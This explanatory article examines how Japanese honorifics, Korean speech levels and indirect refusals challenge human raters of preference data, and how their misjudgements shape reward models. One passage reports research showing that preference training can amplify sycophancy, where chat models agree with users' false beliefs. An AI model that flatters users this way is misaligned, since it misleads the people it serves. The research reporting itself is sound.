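# Pragmatic competence of human raters in non-English preference data

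## What must a rater understand to judge a response in Japanese or Korean?

Preference data are records of people's judgements about responses from chat models, which are language models that answer questions and carry out written requests. Each record, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the better one. The person who supplies the label is called a rater or, in many research papers, an annotator. A developer takes prompts from users or pays people to write them, then gets two responses to each prompt from one or more models. The rater reads both and chooses the better response, following written instructions on what to look for.

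People cannot read every response that a chat model produces during training, so developers use the pairs to train a substitute, a reward model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training pushes the scores of the responses raters chose above those of the responses they passed over, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns wins and losses into numbers. The developer can then adjust the chat model to produce high-scoring responses more often, or have it write several responses and keep the one with the best score. If raters overlook some quality of a response, the reward model cannot learn it from their labels.

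Raters can easily overlook register, the variety of a language that fits a situation, from intimate to formal. English has registers too, but many English sentences suit any reader. "The train leaves at six" works for a sister or a judge. Yasutake (2010), in *Communication and Style Shift in Japanese*, points out that Japanese has no neutral style, so a speaker makes a stylistic choice with every utterance. Korean verb endings impose a similar choice. Two responses can therefore agree on every fact and still differ in whether they are socially appropriate to send.

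### Pragmatic competence and its two halves

Judging that difference requires pragmatic competence, the ability to tell what an utterance does (request, refuse, apologise, warn) and whether its form suits the speaker, the hearer and the situation. The idea comes from language teaching. Youn recounts its history in *Rater Bias in Assessing the Pragmatics of KFL Learners Using FACETS Analysis* (2007), a study of how raters score learners of Korean. Dell Hymes argued in 1972 that knowing a language includes knowing how to use it in a social setting, and Lyle Bachman's 1990 model made pragmatic competence one of the two main parts of language competence.

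Youn also uses the linguist Geoffrey Leech's 1983 distinction between pragmalinguistic and sociopragmatic knowledge. Pragmalinguistic knowledge covers the forms a language offers for acts such as requests. An English speaker can ask for the salt with "pass the salt", "could you pass the salt" or "I was wondering whether you might pass the salt". Sociopragmatic knowledge covers when each form fits. The last form, for example, sounds sarcastic when said to one's brother at breakfast.

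A rater needs pragmalinguistic knowledge to see that two responses differ, and sociopragmatic knowledge to choose reliably between them. 野呂 (Noro) makes a similar distinction between knowing the rules of honorifics and using them appropriately in *敬語に関する規範意識の問題点*, an article about Japanese college students and polite language. Besides relative rank, Noro lists closeness, whether the hearer belongs to the speaker's own group, the formality of the occasion, and the topic as factors that a speaker has to weigh in an instant. Judging them is harder still for a rater, because the prompt may give few clues about any of them.

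Japanese readers drew conclusions about a writer's warmth and ability from wording alone in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026). The study compared emails written by learners of Japanese with versions that native writers had reworded with the same content. The emails asked for a recommendation letter, asked for a deadline extension or declined a request. Each of 1,536 native Japanese raters read one email, with no information about its writer, and rated the writer on five-point scales. Learners' emails scored 1.11 points lower on fluency, 0.57 lower on status (whether the writer seemed intelligent, competent and educated) and 0.49 lower on solidarity (whether the writer seemed approachable, trustworthy and considerate). These gaps reflect non-native wording as a whole, including grammar slips, so they don't measure the effect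 of politeness by itself.

### Japanese honorifics

Honorifics are word forms and endings that express respect for the hearer or the person being spoken about. Sugo (2021) quotes the Japanese government's definition, under which a speaker who uses honorifics expresses an attitude toward the people concerned as well as the content. The verb "eat" illustrates the main forms. *敬語の使い方* ("How to use honorifics"), a training handout for working adults, lists these forms and those of other common verbs.

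| Form | "Eat" | What it encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | *taberu* | No courtesy toward the hearer |
| Polite | *tabemasu* | Courtesy toward the hearer, whoever is eating |
| Respectful | *meshiagaru* | Respect for the person who eats |
| Humble | *itadaku* | Modesty about the speaker's own eating |

The polite form concerns the hearer, while the respectful and humble forms concern the person who acts. A sentence can combine them, as in *meshiagarimasu*, which is respectful toward the eater and polite toward the hearer.

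Suppose a chat model drafts a line for a host to say to a client over lunch. *Dōzo meshiagatte kudasai* and *dōzo itadaite kudasai* both translate as "please help yourself", but the second uses the humble verb for the client's eating, which lowers the client. The sentence is grammatical and has a polite ending, so a rater who looks only for signs of courtesy could miss the mistake. According to the handout, mistakes of this kind can come across as rude or give offence.

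To judge whether a Japanese response uses the right verbs for a superior, a rater must also consider who is listening. Miyagi Prefecture's *敬語の用法*, a school worksheet, defines humble language as lowering one's own actions or those of one's family. The same logic extends to the workplace. An employee uses respectful verbs about the company president when talking to colleagues, but humble verbs when talking to a client, because in front of an outsider the president counts as part of the speaker's own group. A rater who marks the humble verb as disrespectful to the president is penalizing correct usage.

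文化審議会's *敬語の指針* (2007), the official guidelines on honorifics from Japan's Council for Cultural Affairs, draws finer distinctions, replacing the traditional three classes with five. It divides humble forms into those for acts directed at a person who deserves deference and those for speaking courteously to a listener, and it adds a class of "beautifying" words such as *o-sake*. This division helps explain the error in a learner's sentence that Sugo cites, *mainichi kawa e itte o-oyogi shite orimasu*, "I go to the river every day and swim". The learner put "swim" into the humble form for acts directed at someone, but swimming isn't directed at anyone. Sugo also describes an international student who tried to ask an online audience whether they could see the slides by saying *o-mie ni narimasu ka*. This is an honorific form of the verb for being visible, but Japanese speakers use it for a respected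 person's arrival.

A Japanese response can be too plain or too polite. Yasutake observes that superiors, elders and strangers may find the plain style rude or impudent. Between close friends, the plain style conveys ease and solidarity, while the polite style keeps a distance that the other person may not want. Raters also can't judge a response by counting polite endings, because the right ending depends on grammar and genre. In *taifu ga kuru to omoimasu*, "I think a typhoon is coming", only the main verb takes the polite ending, and making the inner verb polite as well (*kimasu to omoimasu*) sounds awkward. Scholarly prose uses another ending, *de aru*, so a chat model that wrote a research abstract in the polite style would be using the wrong register.

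Yasutake argues that a polite ending signals that the speaker is addressing somebody, whereas a bare plain sentence only puts a thought into words. This departs from the common view that politeness explains the two styles. Under both views, a message to a stranger takes polite endings, but Yasutake's better explains why plain forms offend nobody in diary entries and scientific prose.

### Korean speech levels

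Korean sorts its sentence endings into speech levels, grammatical grades of politeness toward the hearer. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation*, list six, two of which are falling out of use. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoCar*, a test of Korean-speaking car assistants, work with the three most common in modern conversation. The sentence "It is raining" takes these shapes:

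| Speech level | "It is raining" | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| *Hapsyo* | *Biga omnida* | First meetings, formal reports, safety alerts |
| *Haeyo* | *Biga wayo* | Everyday polite talk; a common default for AI assistants |
| *Hae* | *Biga wa* | Close family and friends |

A stranger who uses *hae* presumes an intimacy that does not exist, or talks down to the hearer as an adult might to a child. *Hapsyo* from a close friend can sound cold, or like a joke. Choosing the wrong one of the two polite levels, *hapsyo* and *haeyo*, is less serious but still matters, since an official notice in *haeyo* may read as chatty. Korean speakers mix these two levels in ordinary polite conversation, so a rater has to distinguish normal alternation from a lapse into *hae*.

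Recognising the forms takes some skill. Jeong and colleagues list *-da* and *-kka* among the typical final syllables of both *hapsyo* and *hae*, so a rater can't always tell the level from the last syllable. They had three people check whether each response kept to a level fixed in advance, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.95 for *hae*, 0.80 for *haeyo* and 0.65 for *hapsyo*. A rater of preference pairs often also has to work out which level the situation calls for.

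Speech level shows respect for the hearer, which Yoon and colleagues distinguish from respect for people mentioned in the sentence. Korean marks both. Someone telling a younger brother that their grandmother is asleep says *halmeoni jumusyeo*, with an honorific verb for the grandmother and a *hae* ending for the brother. A rater who expects a single level of politeness throughout would call this inconsistent, though it is normal in a Korean family. Youn cites the linguist Ho-min Sohn's claim that Korean speakers cannot perform speech acts without taking honorifics into account.

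### One preference pair in two registers

A user might ask a chat model to write a one-line message in Korean asking a bank's help desk who handles new accounts. The model offers two drafts, both adapted for this example from a question that Yoon and colleagues give at several speech levels with the same English gloss.

| Draft | Korean | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| A | *Gyejwa gaeseol nuga damdanghae?* | Who is responsible for creating an account? |
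| B | *Gyejwa gaeseol nuga damdanghamnikka?* | Who is responsible for creating an account? |

Suppose two Korean drafts of a message to a bank's help desk use the same verb stem and the same words for "account", "creating" and "who", but draft A ends in the casual *hae* speech level and draft B in the formal *hapsyo* level. B is clearly better, because A addresses an unknown employee as the writer would address a close friend. If the message were instead to an old school friend who works at the bank, A would be better and B would sound oddly stiff. The correct label depends on the relationship between writer and reader, which the rater has to guess if the prompt doesn't state it.

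A rater who sees only the English column cannot tell the drafts apart. Jeong and colleagues left the honorific items out of a table of translated examples because the English did not show the distinctions. A translator could render draft A as "Hey, who does new accounts?", but would then have made the rater's judgement for them. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, notes that English has no grammatical honorifics and that machine translation into Japanese is frequently too casual or misapplies honorifics.

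### Sentence-final particles

Japanese speakers also adjust their stance toward the hearer with particles, short words at the end of a sentence. Yasutake lists nine equivalents of "That's right", including *sono tōri da*, *sono tōri da yo* and *sono tōri da ne*. *Yo* marks the content as news to the hearer, and speakers use it to assure, contradict or warn. They use *ne* to seek the hearer's agreement or confirmation, somewhat like "isn't it?".

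Because *yo* implies that the hearer did not know something, Yasutake advises caution when using it with superiors. If a student tells a professor *sore wa chigaimasu yo*, "that's wrong", the *yo* makes it sound as if the professor needed correcting, even if the content is true and the polite ending *-masu* is suitable. A newcomer who says *Tanaka desu ne* as an introduction seems to ask the others to confirm the newcomer's own name. Leaving out *ne* can also be a mistake. Without it, *ii tenki desu*, "it's nice weather", sounds more like an announcement to a neighbour than a friendly remark.

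Particles are harder for a rater to judge than verb forms because no table matches a particle to a social rank. The right particle depends on who already knows what, so the rater has to keep track of that through the whole conversation.

### Indirect refusal

A response can convey something without saying it outright, which is called an implicature. *Pragmatic Competence Evaluation of Large Language Models for the Korean Language* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Yeong-hee, who hears Cheol-su practising the violin and remarks that her dog plays better. Listeners would take this as criticism of Cheol-su's playing, not as information about the dog. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by arguing that people in conversation expect one another to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. When a remark obviously breaks one of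 these expectations, the hearer assumes that the speaker is still cooperating and looks for a meaning that would make sense of it.

Japanese speakers often refuse without saying no, by leaving a sentence unfinished. A colleague proposes dinner on Saturday, and the reply is *doyōbi wa chotto...*, literally "Saturday is a little...". The hearer reasons that the speaker could easily have finished the sentence and would not have needed to hesitate before accepting, so the missing part must be unwelcome and the answer is no. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives *chotto...* as an example of an inference that a translation does not reveal. In Korean, *saenggakhae bolgeyo*, "I'll think about it", can also be a refusal.

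If a user asks for a reply declining a client's invitation, a rater who reads literally may mark down an indirect draft as vague or unfinished and reward one that says *ikemasen* ("I can't go"). The direct draft is clear and correct and has a polite ending, but it may embarrass the client. Raters can also make the opposite mistake and read a hint where none was meant. Yasutake describes a Japanese speaker who remarks on being cold while out walking with an English companion. The companion takes this as a hint and offers a coat, whereas a Japanese companion would simply have agreed that it was cold. Some questions also need a plain answer in any language, such as when a user asks a chat model whether two medicines are safe together.

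Indirectness is hard to isolate well enough to measure. Braun wrote 56 test items on refusal, each with a fitting and an unfitting reply, to test whether a small Japanese model tracked the difference. The indirect replies were much longer than the direct ones, and the scenarios differed in more than the feature being tested, so Braun attributed the results to faulty test items. Preference pairs can be confounded in the same way. When a rater picks the longer and gentler of two refusals, the label does not record whether the rater chose it for its length or its tact.

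### Politeness in other languages

Languages differ in where their grammar marks politeness. French speakers choose between *tu* and *vous* for "you". Hindi has three such pronouns, *tū*, *tum* and *āp*, and the verb changes to match. Japanese speakers usually leave out "you" and mark the relationship in the verb. A French rater will know from experience that the wrong form of address can offend, but will not have learned from French which Japanese verb for "eat" suits a client. Nor will they have learned that Japanese employees use honorific verbs for their company president when speaking to colleagues, but humble verbs for the same president when speaking to a customer.

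Habits from a first language may also persist after a learner has mastered the forms. Youn reports a 2004 study by Andrew Byon, who compared how American learners of Korean, native Korean speakers and native English speakers made requests. The learners' Korean requests followed English patterns, and the learners varied the core of the request less than native speakers did when the relative power of speaker and hearer changed.

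## How does a misjudged politeness level reach the reward model?

Training a reward model turns the share of votes that a response wins into a difference between two scores. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links the two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of responses A and B to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it.

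For each preference pair, the training loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.05 if that probability was 95% and 3.0 if it was 5%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

Each label raises the score of the response the rater chose and lowers the score of the other. The change is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. Suppose 68% of raters choose A and 32% choose B, and let P be the model's probability that a rater chooses A. The upward and downward changes balance when 0.68 × (1 − P) = 0.32 × P, which gives P = 0.68. The model therefore reproduces the vote share, and the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. This is exact for one pair fitted on its own. A real reward model is a neural network that fits thousands of pairs at once,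 so it only approximates this result, and it has to rely on features that winning responses have in common.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO). They train the chat model on the pairs with the same formula, using the chat model's own probabilities in place of the scores. Misjudged labels affect both methods.

### Three ways to misjudge register

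Some raters don't care whether a Korean ending is casual or formal, so they pick a response at random, which adds noise to the labels.

Other raters introduce bias by consistently applying a wrong norm, such as that the more polite response is always better. A rater who believes this will label a message to a bank correctly and a message to an old friend wrongly, but will look reliable in any dataset where most prompts call for polite forms. Bias differs from severity, a rater's general tendency to give low or high scores, which cancels out when one rater compares two responses.

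Raters may also notice register but rank it below everything else. If asked which draft suits a bank, they would answer correctly. But when the drafts also differ in accuracy, detail or length, raters decide on those grounds and use register only to break ties.

An experiment in English suggests how a wrong politeness norm might arise. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked 156 people and three language models to write feedback on performances such as a presentation. Each scenario gave the speaker's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and most also gave the goal of being informative, kind, or both. The 156 evaluators who compared the replies preferred the model's to the human's in 66% of trials. Yet the models hedged and softened their feedback even when the speaker had loved the performance, whereas people switched to open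 praise. Zhao and Hawkins warn that listeners may take hedged praise to mean a lower opinion.

The evaluators paid some attention to context. Given two human replies, one written for the stated goal and one for a different goal, they chose the fitting reply about 66% of the time. Zhao and Hawkins could not explain why evaluators preferred the models' replies, but guessed that they sometimes skipped the stated goal and opinion and picked whatever sounded nicer. A Korean rater with that habit would favour *hapsyo* even in a message to a close friend.

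### A worked example

The two Korean drafts to a bank's help desk differ only in their endings: one uses the casual *hae* and the other the formal *hapsyo*. If every rater is competent, and competent raters choose the formal draft 95% of the time, the fitted reward gap between the drafts is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

If 60% of the raters are indifferent and split evenly, the formal draft wins 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 68% of the votes, and the gap falls to 0.75. The reward model still scores the formal draft higher, but by only a quarter as much. If that 60% instead choose the casual draft 80% of the time, perhaps because it seems friendlier, the formal draft wins 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 50%, and the gap falls to zero even though 40% of the raters know the norm well.

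Developers often collect several labels for each pair and keep the majority choice. The table shows the results for three raters drawn at random from each pool.

| Rater pool | Single votes for the right draft | Score gap | Majorities of three for the right draft | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All competent | 95% | 2.94 | 99% | 4.92 |
| 60% indifferent | 68% | 0.75 | 76% | 1.14 |
| 60% with a wrong norm | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
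| 70% with a wrong norm | 42.5% | −0.30 | 39% | −0.45 |

Majority voting reduces the noise from indifferent raters but does not remove bias. If individual raters choose the wrong draft more than half the time, as in the last row, majority voting makes the labels worse.

The table also assumes that raters err independently, but raters recruited and trained by one agency may share an idea of what is polite. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with judgements correlated at 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation leaves the average bias unchanged but makes it harder to measure. These figures are illustrative because the paper has no data from actual raters, and the bias it proposes comes from stressful working conditions, not ideas of politeness.

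Raters who give register the lowest priority still choose correctly in this example, because the drafts differ only in register. They would pass a qualifying test made of such pairs, although they would neglect register in ordinary work.

### When register varies with length and content

Responses in real preference pairs seldom differ only in register. Suppose raters prefer the longer response 70% of the time and ignore register whenever the lengths differ. The reward model would then give ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points for greater length and none for the right register.

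Suppose also that the more polite response in every pair is the longer one. This is an extreme case, but polite endings often add syllables, and Braun's indirect Japanese refusals were much longer than the direct ones. The labels would then show only that long, polite responses beat short, plain ones by 0.85 points. The reward model would fit the labels equally well whether it attributed that gap to length, to politeness, or to some of each. The difference would matter only when the model later scored a short, polite response against a long, plain one.

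Indifferent raters make this problem worse. If the total score is the sum of the points for length and register, a register gap of 2.94 outweighs a length advantage of 0.85, but the reduced gap of 0.75 does not. A long message to the bank in *hae* would then outscore a short one in *hapsyo*, although no rater preferred *hae*.

Differences in content can distort the reward for register too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse why chat models come to agree with users' false beliefs (sycophancy). Much of their mathematics applies to any property that a response either has or lacks. In their analysis, only pairs in which exactly one response has the property can create a reward gap. If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the votes, the average log-odds across those pairs determine the gap's direction.

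Responses can win most of the votes on average and still have negative average log-odds. For example, the response in the right register might win 60% of the votes in each of nine equally weighted pairs, but only 1% in a tenth, where it contains a glaring factual error. It then wins 54% of the votes on average, but its average log-odds are about −0.09. Responses in the right register therefore get a slightly lower average reward because of an error unrelated to register.

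### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

When developers train a chat model towards higher scores, they usually add a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(score / penalty weight). A score gap between two responses therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by exp(gap / penalty weight).

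Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this formula to calculate the effect of a small bias. If the vote moves from 50% to 53%, the score gap moves by 0.12. With a penalty of 0.1, that change multiplies the odds of the chat model using the favoured form by about 3.3. A model that had used two forms equally often would then use the favoured one 77% of the time, or 92% with a penalty of 0.05.

A higher reward for one politeness form can shift the chat model toward it only if the model already produces both forms. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is how often the original model's responses have the rewarded property. If a model answers every Korean prompt in *haeyo*, a higher reward for *hapsyo* will not change its answers.

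Shapira and colleagues also tested how reward affects behaviour, using questions from English benchmarks. In each prompt, the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. A model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and public reward models scored the responses. On about 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then sampled several new responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This supports their account of amplification, but they used existing reward models and didn't vary the raters.

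A study of English vocabulary suggests how slight the original preference might be. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with the version tuned for chat, which used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. They recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, to compare pairs of scientific abstracts. After excluding careless participants, they found that the abstract with more of the words the chat version overused received 52.4% of the votes. A slight preference may have led to a much larger difference in word use, but Juzek and Ward did not train a model on these votes, and the two Llama versions also differ in other ways.

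Later models can lose such habits. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) measured how much more often "delve" appeared in research abstracts after a model had revised them. The odds ratio fell from about 380 with GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.7 with GPT-5. But "delve" was notorious by then, and a misplaced Korean verb ending is easier to miss, especially for a developer who can't read Korean.

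### What reward models absorb from raters

Reward models can pick up information about who the raters were. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used PRISM, which is in English except for a few responses, and the English part of Community Alignment. They trained a small reward model 25 times on different subsets of each dataset. Each pair of responses appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five, so they could compare how well the model ranked the pair with and without training on it.

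In Community Alignment, the reward model did much worse on unseen pairs from raters who had at most finished secondary school. Their English proficiency and topics did not differ noticeably from those of other raters, but nearly all of them came from a second recruitment wave. The model never received data on education or recruitment, so the difference must have come from these raters' prompts and choices. Raters with unusual ideas about register could affect the model in a similar way.

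Verhoeven and colleagues also estimated how well features of a pair predicted whether the reward model would rank it correctly. In PRISM, a group of features that included length had a weight of 0.36 for unseen pairs and 0.15 for pairs the model had trained on. The model relied more on length and complexity when it had not memorized the right answer. Politeness had weights of only 0.02 to 0.07 across the two datasets, while the identity of the chat model that wrote the response had weights of 0.44 to 0.47 in PRISM.

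These weights do not show how much reward politeness earned, and an automatic classifier supplied the politeness ratings. They are also a poor guide to Japanese or Korean, where politeness is part of the grammar. The reward model ranked the few non-English responses in PRISM much less accurately when it had not seen the pair in training.

Reward models also tend to hide disagreement between raters. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two English datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs with four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs with three to five). Raters diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so developers who train on it don't see them.

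Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of the disputed pairs into ten categories by cause of disagreement, and some pairs had more than one cause. The amount of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. They concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste or unclear prompts. None of the categories covers register. Two Korean raters who disagree about a verb ending may also have different tastes, or one may know the norm and the other may not.

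Zhang and colleagues then checked whether reward models gave closer scores to the two responses when raters disagreed. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection of disputed pairs, Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether trained on majority labels or on every individual label. In the worked example, a single score gap would likewise look the same whether all raters were unsure or two confident groups offset each other. A model that predicted both an average score and a spread for each response did better, at 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences just as accurately. Such a model could flag a dispute about register but could not identify which raters were right.

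Research on English dialects offers a closer parallel to register. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used translation rules to convert a standard test of reward models from mainstream American English into African American Language. After translation, the 17 reward models they tested ranked responses four percentage points less accurately on average. All 17 also scored mainstream responses higher than their translated versions, but only six scored the mainstream version higher when the pairs were written by humans. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from awkward translations, which speakers of African American Language had rated as only moderately natural.

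*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores that seven reward models gave to survey answers with the views of American demographic groups. Some models matched public opinion much better than others, but the groups they matched best were largely the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Neither study traces these patterns to particular raters. Developers build reward models from language models, and the patterns could have come from those models' earlier training on text.

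### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied raters' pragmatic competence, trained a reward model on each group's labels and compared the results. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then used DPO to tune separate chat models on ratings from different social groups, such as women and men or liberals and conservatives. The models differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on measures of toxicity and emotional awareness.

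That result shows that changing the raters can change the chat model. But Ali and colleagues grouped raters by demographics and did not test their language skills. The German raters read machine translations of English material, and none of the rating scales covered register. The study also found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the majority rating, so how developers handle disagreement among raters may matter as well as which raters they recruit.

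Suitable data are scarce even for better-known biases. *BA-DPO* (2026) introduces a version of DPO that estimates how strongly raters favour an attribute of a response, either as one bias shared by all raters or with a separate adjustment for each. According to the paper, no known public preference dataset both identified individual raters and had gender- or race-coded markers in the responses. To apply the method to speech levels, researchers would need to know who labelled each pair and which speech level each response used.

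Preference training may improve pragmatic skill. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025), a language model judged pragmatic competence and scored DPO-tuned models higher than earlier versions of the same models. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters already averaged about 6 out of 10. A reward model built on such a model may therefore be somewhat sensitive to register before it is trained on any labels, which could reduce the effect of poor ones.

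The claim that misjudged speech levels distort reward models is therefore an inference. The Bradley-Terry formula shows how wrong labels change scores, and the studies of other traits suggest that the effect can persist in real models. We don't yet know how often raters misjudge register, how strongly their errors correlate, or how much a reward model's earlier training makes up for them.

Researchers could test this by giving the same Korean preference pairs to raters with high and low scores on a test of pragmatic competence. They would train one reward model on each group's labels, then compare the two models on new pairs that differ only in speech level. Some of those pairs should call for the casual level, *hae*, because otherwise a reward model that had only learned to prefer the politer response would pass.

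## Does being a native speaker make someone a reliable judge of politeness?

Being a native speaker helps a rater judge politeness but does not guarantee reliable judgments. People who grew up with Korean have heard its speech levels since childhood and have seen others take offence at the wrong one. In some languages, people agree much more about politeness when rating their first language than their second. But a rater can know a norm and still give it little weight, and two native speakers can grow up with different norms. Even trained native speakers with similar backgrounds often disagree about the same sentences.

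Most of the evidence comes from language testing, where raters give each utterance a score. A rater's severity therefore matters more in these studies than in preference pairs, where it cancels out.

### The same people rating two languages

In *TyDIP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) had the same people rate requests in their first language and in English. The requests came from messages between Wikipedia editors. The first languages were Afrikaans, French, Hindi, Hungarian, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Tamil and Vietnamese. For each language, they took 500 requests, each two consecutive sentences long, with the second ending in a question mark. Three people scored every request from −3 (very impolite) to +3 (very polite).

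Srinivasan and Choi hired raters through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants, and accepted only people with the right first language and an approval rate above 98% on earlier tasks. The raters also had to know English, which let everyone use the same instructions. Candidates then took a test in which they translated five requests from their first language into English and scored how polite each request was. Srinivasan and Choi dropped candidates whose translations were too close to Google Translate's, since these might have been copied, and candidates whose scores were far from a language model's predictions. Fifteen people took the test in each language, and between seven and eleven passed, with eleven passing in Korean.

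The model in that test had learned politeness from English labels. Srinivasan and Choi included only requests that it rated as very polite or very impolite, and researchers who knew four of the languages found those ratings mostly correct. Even so, the test may have excluded some native speakers because their norms differed from English ones. Excluding them would also have raised agreement among those who remained.

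Each batch contained five English requests and fifteen in the rater's first language. Srinivasan and Choi measured agreement between raters with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the requests in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Raters' first language | Agreement on English requests | Agreement on first-language requests |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.34 | 0.60 |
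| Spanish | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Hungarian | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Hindi | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| French | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Russian | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Vietnamese | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Afrikaans | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Tamil | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Korean speakers agreed far more about politeness in Korean (a correlation of 0.60) than in English (0.34). If scores follow a bell curve, two raters would put a random pair of requests in the same order about 71% of the time in Korean and about 62% of the time in English. Guessing would give 50%.

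Korean, Spanish and Hungarian account for nearly three quarters of the average gap between raters' agreement in their own language and in English. The gap is tiny in Vietnamese and Afrikaans. The paper's text states that all nine groups agreed more in their own language, but Tamil speakers agreed slightly more about English. Each language had only about 33 batches, so differences this small could be due to chance.

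The Korean result fits the idea that people judge politeness more reliably in their first language. But Korean marks politeness in its grammar, so Korean requests may be easier to tell apart than English ones for any reader. To separate these explanations, researchers would need native English speakers to rate the English requests by the same procedure, or fluent learners of Korean to rate the Korean ones. The English sets were also shorter, which makes their correlations noisier and slightly lower on average, though probably not by enough to explain a gap of 0.26.

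The Korean raters agreed closely, but they may not have been judging speech levels. The instructions told them to consider both the wording of a request and what it asked for or implied. One Korean editor pointed to a web address and asked another, *wae nimeun geugeoseul ttareuji aneuseyo?*, "why don't you follow it?" The sentence addresses the reader with the respectful *nim* and ends in an honorific verb form, yet the raters gave it an average score of −0.95, apparently because they took it as an accusation. A rater who judges a preference pair this way may be judging well, but the label doesn't show what they thought of the verb ending.

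### Judging politeness through a translation

A developer without Korean raters might show English speakers a translation instead. Srinivasan and Choi put language models in a similar position. They trained the models on English politeness labels, then tested whether they could tell the most polite quarter of each language's requests from the least polite quarter. The two quarters together contained 250 requests per language, and guessing would get half of them right.

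XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, classified 78.4% of the Korean requests correctly. RoBERTa, an English model, classified 69.2% correctly after Google Translate had turned the same requests into English. This comparison changes the model as well as the language, so translation may not explain the whole drop. XLM-RoBERTa classified 75.2% of the translations correctly, so with the same model, translation lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, or eight requests out of 250. Srinivasan and Choi prompted GPT-3 without any politeness training, and its accuracy fell further with translation, from 70.8% to 62.0%.

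Both models tested on the Korean requests and their translations did worse on the translations, which suggests that some politeness was lost. The pattern is weaker across all nine languages. XLM-RoBERTa averaged 80.8% on the originals and 80.1% on the translations, and it did better on the translations for Hindi, Spanish, French and Russian. Much of what makes a request rude, such as an accusation, survives translation. The task also left out the middle half of the requests, where a verb ending might have made the difference.

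People did better than the models on this task. Srinivasan and Choi compared one rater's scores with the average of the other two and found that they agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite around 90% of the time, with especially strong agreement in Korean and Hungarian. But the researchers had used all three raters' scores to select the most and least polite requests, which makes agreement more likely. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how well a native speaker would separate two responses of similar politeness.

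### Second-language speakers as judges

The TyDiP raters judged English as second-language speakers, but none of them judged Korean that way. Other research directly compares the judgments of native and second-language speakers, mostly of English.

Alemi and Tajeddin (2013), in *Pragmatic Rating of L2 Refusal*, sent six refusals written by Iranian students of English to 50 teachers who were native English speakers from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and to 50 teachers in Iran who spoke English as a second language. The teachers scored each refusal for appropriateness on a five-point scale and explained their scores.

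The native speakers were most concerned with whether the student gave a reason for refusing, while the teachers in Iran most often mentioned politeness. The teachers in Iran also gave higher scores and agreed less with one another. Only native speakers commented on whether the student refused clearly, thanked the other person or made an excuse that sounded dishonest.

Raters who look for courtesy first may choose the wrong response even when they recognise every polite expression in it. Suppose a chat model drafts two replies declining a lunch invitation. One apologises repeatedly but gives no reason, and the other is plainer and explains that the writer has a meeting. The teachers in Iran might have preferred the first draft and the native speakers the second.

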